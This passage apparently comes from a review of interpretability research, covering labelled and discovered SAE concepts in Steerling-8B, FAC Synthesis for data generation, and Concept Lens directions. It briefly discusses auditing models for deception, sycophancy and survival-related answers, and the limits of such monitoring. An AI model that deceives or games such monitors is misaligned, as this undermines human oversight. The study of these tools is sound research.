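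Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* calls the labelled concepts a "human-labeled library", although language models produced nearly all of the names and labels.

Labels for rare concepts could hardly change this measure. Even if a concept present in one passage in 100,000 accounted for the entire output there, it would raise the average by no more than about 0.001 percentage points, although an auditor might care about that passage more than all the others. After the second training stage, only the 32 highest-scoring labelled concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered ones contribute to the output at each token, so a newly labelled concept contributes only where it ranks among those 32.

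### Labelled and discovered concepts

A short list of labels would matter less if the discovered concepts were as good as the labelled ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) compares the two groups. Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking for a theme shared by the words its direction promotes most strongly. It found concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. A library built from tags about subject and tone could easily lack these, which supports the argument for discovering concepts that nobody listed.

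The coherence score combines three measurements of the model's representations. A language model assigned the other scores, from 0 to 10, after reading each concept's name and top words. The table shows where most concepts fell.

| Measure | Labelled concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.35–0.45 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Crispness | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Usefulness | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Controversiality | 0–2 | 0–2 |

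Guide Labs suggests that the discovered concepts' lower coherence may come from the lack of curated labels. Another cause could be the way the model saves parameters. According to Guide Labs' later account, all 101,196 discovered directions are combinations of the same 256 directions, while each labelled direction can use all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. This would make discovered concepts harder to separate, and separation is one of the three measurements in the coherence score.

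The equal ratings for crispness and usefulness are weaker evidence than they look, because the judge rated the discovered concepts from their top words and from names that someone had chosen using those same words. It did not see the passages on which a concept fired, so it could not tell whether the concept also fired on something unrelated. The low controversiality scores also have a downside, because they suggest that neither group has many concepts for the sensitive topics that auditors tend to look for.

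In an ablation on a smaller model, using five discovered concepts for every labelled one gave no measurable improvement over using three.

### Finding what a dataset lacks

An unsupervised SAE can also show which concepts are missing from a collection of examples. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose what a language model should write next. The method, FAC Synthesis, is named after a measure the paper calls feature activation coverage.

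They start with a large reference collection of text relevant to a task, such as detecting toxicity. A language model reads the descriptions of the SAE's latents and picks out the relevant ones. A latent counts as covered if at least one example activates it above a threshold. If $F_{ref}$ is the set of relevant latents covered by the reference text and $F_{gen}$ the set covered by the generated data, then

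$$\mathrm{FAC}=\frac{|F_{gen}|}{|F_{ref}|}.$$

With 200 relevant latents in the reference text and 150 of them in the generated data, FAC is 0.75 and 50 latents are missing. For each missing latent, the method works in two steps:

1. A language model writes a few texts from the latent's description. The SAE scores them, and the researchers keep one that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly.
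2. The language model sees this pair as a demonstration and writes more texts. The researchers discard any that do not activate the latent enough and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.

The SAE filter addresses AxBench's problem with overly broad descriptions. A text about the Eiffel Tower should fail to activate a Golden Gate Bridge latent, so the filter would remove it.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the results. The table compares FAC Synthesis with training on a full human-annotated dataset and with the best of seven other ways of generating data. The steering rows show the difference in the model's accuracy between adding a steering vector and subtracting it.

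| Task | Human-annotated data | Best other generated data | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | 49.6% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting preferred replies (accuracy) | 71.2% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Steering sycophancy | 28.0% | 21.3% | 40.7% |
| Steering survival-related answers | 14.0% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Following instructions (win rate, adjusted for length) | 7.2% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

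On instruction following, 2,000 examples gave about the same win rate as 300,000 from an earlier method, MAGPIE. Coverage also correlated with task performance, at 0.95. For these tasks, choosing examples to fill gaps helped far more than adding examples indiscriminately.

But FAC can detect a missing concept only if the SAE has a latent for it. If no latent responds to deception, a dataset without any deception can still score 1. FAC also counts a latent as covered once a single example activates it, but one example is far too few to train a supervised latent.

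### From missing features to new labels

Li and colleagues used their examples to improve language models, not to train an SAE. A loop that kept adding supervised concepts would need several more steps:

1. Discover candidates by looking for latents that fire on natural text but match no existing label. Examining the passages that the SAE reconstructs worst could reveal concepts for which it has no latent.
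2. Name each candidate from passages that activate it at different strengths, because the strongest examples alone can mislead.
3. Have people, or a model from another family, judge new passages for the named concept without seeing whether the latent fired. These should include near misses and passages from a keyword search, so that the check can find what the latent overlooks.
4. Reserve a latent for each concept that passes, and train it on the checked labels, using natural text as well as generated examples.
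5. Train the remaining latents without labels and look for new candidates among them.

FAC Synthesis supplies much of the first step and a way to write examples for the fourth. The third step matters most because, without it, the old latent would select the training examples for its replacement, and the new latent would miss the same cases.

At the crowd workers' rate, checking 100 passages for each of 1,000 candidates would cost about $17,000. Doing the same for all of Steerling-8B's discovered concepts would cost about $1.7 million. Guide Labs hopes future work will include libraries that adapt and that users can extend.

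### Directions made on demand

An auditor with one concept in mind may not need a library. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) builds a direction for any phrase from the model's activations. Its method, Concept Lens, extends older "lens" tools, which translate an activation into the single tokens it makes more likely. An older tool might show "black" for an activation that represents a black hole. Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" is a poor solution, because "hole black" would get the same average.

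Concept Lens puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states an unrelated fact, that Paris is the capital of France. While the model reads the unrelated fact, its activations still carry traces of the phrase. If $h_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$ after phrase $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the background activation at that position, the direction is

$$v_C=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C)-\mu_t\big).$$

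The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and the researchers set them once for each model using single-token concepts. A further calculation adapts the direction to the layer the user wants to inspect. The concept's score depends on how closely the adapted direction aligns with that layer's activation.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the directions keep their meaning by splitting 500 single-token words, such as "airport", into two pieces each. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the direction built from the pieces was closer to the original word's direction than to any of the other 499. Averaging the directions of the pieces, or using only the first, succeeded at most 66.8% of the time.

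A further test covered five models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,400 sentences that require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model should first identify the object as a black hole. Concept Lens, which must generate candidate phrases before scoring them, placed the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of sentences with one underlying lens and 54.5% with another. An earlier method that uses a predefined list did so for 21.7%.

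Most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the proposed candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. An auditor who already knows which concept to look for has this easier task, because they can add the phrase themselves.

Swapping one concept's direction for another also moved the model's answers towards those that fit the new concept, so the directions can affect what the model does. Some of the examples are close to what would be useful for monitoring. In one, a model gave the same answer to two puzzles, one of which was contradictory. On the contradictory puzzle, Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements", a phrase that a fixed list of subjects would be unlikely to include.

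The test was lenient, because a concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any of several layers. It also measured how often Concept Lens finds a concept that should be there, but not how often it produces false positives. A direction built from the phrase "deceptive reply" may capture the model reading about deception rather than deceiving. An auditor would still need labelled examples of both to find out which it captures and to choose a threshold for raising an alarm.
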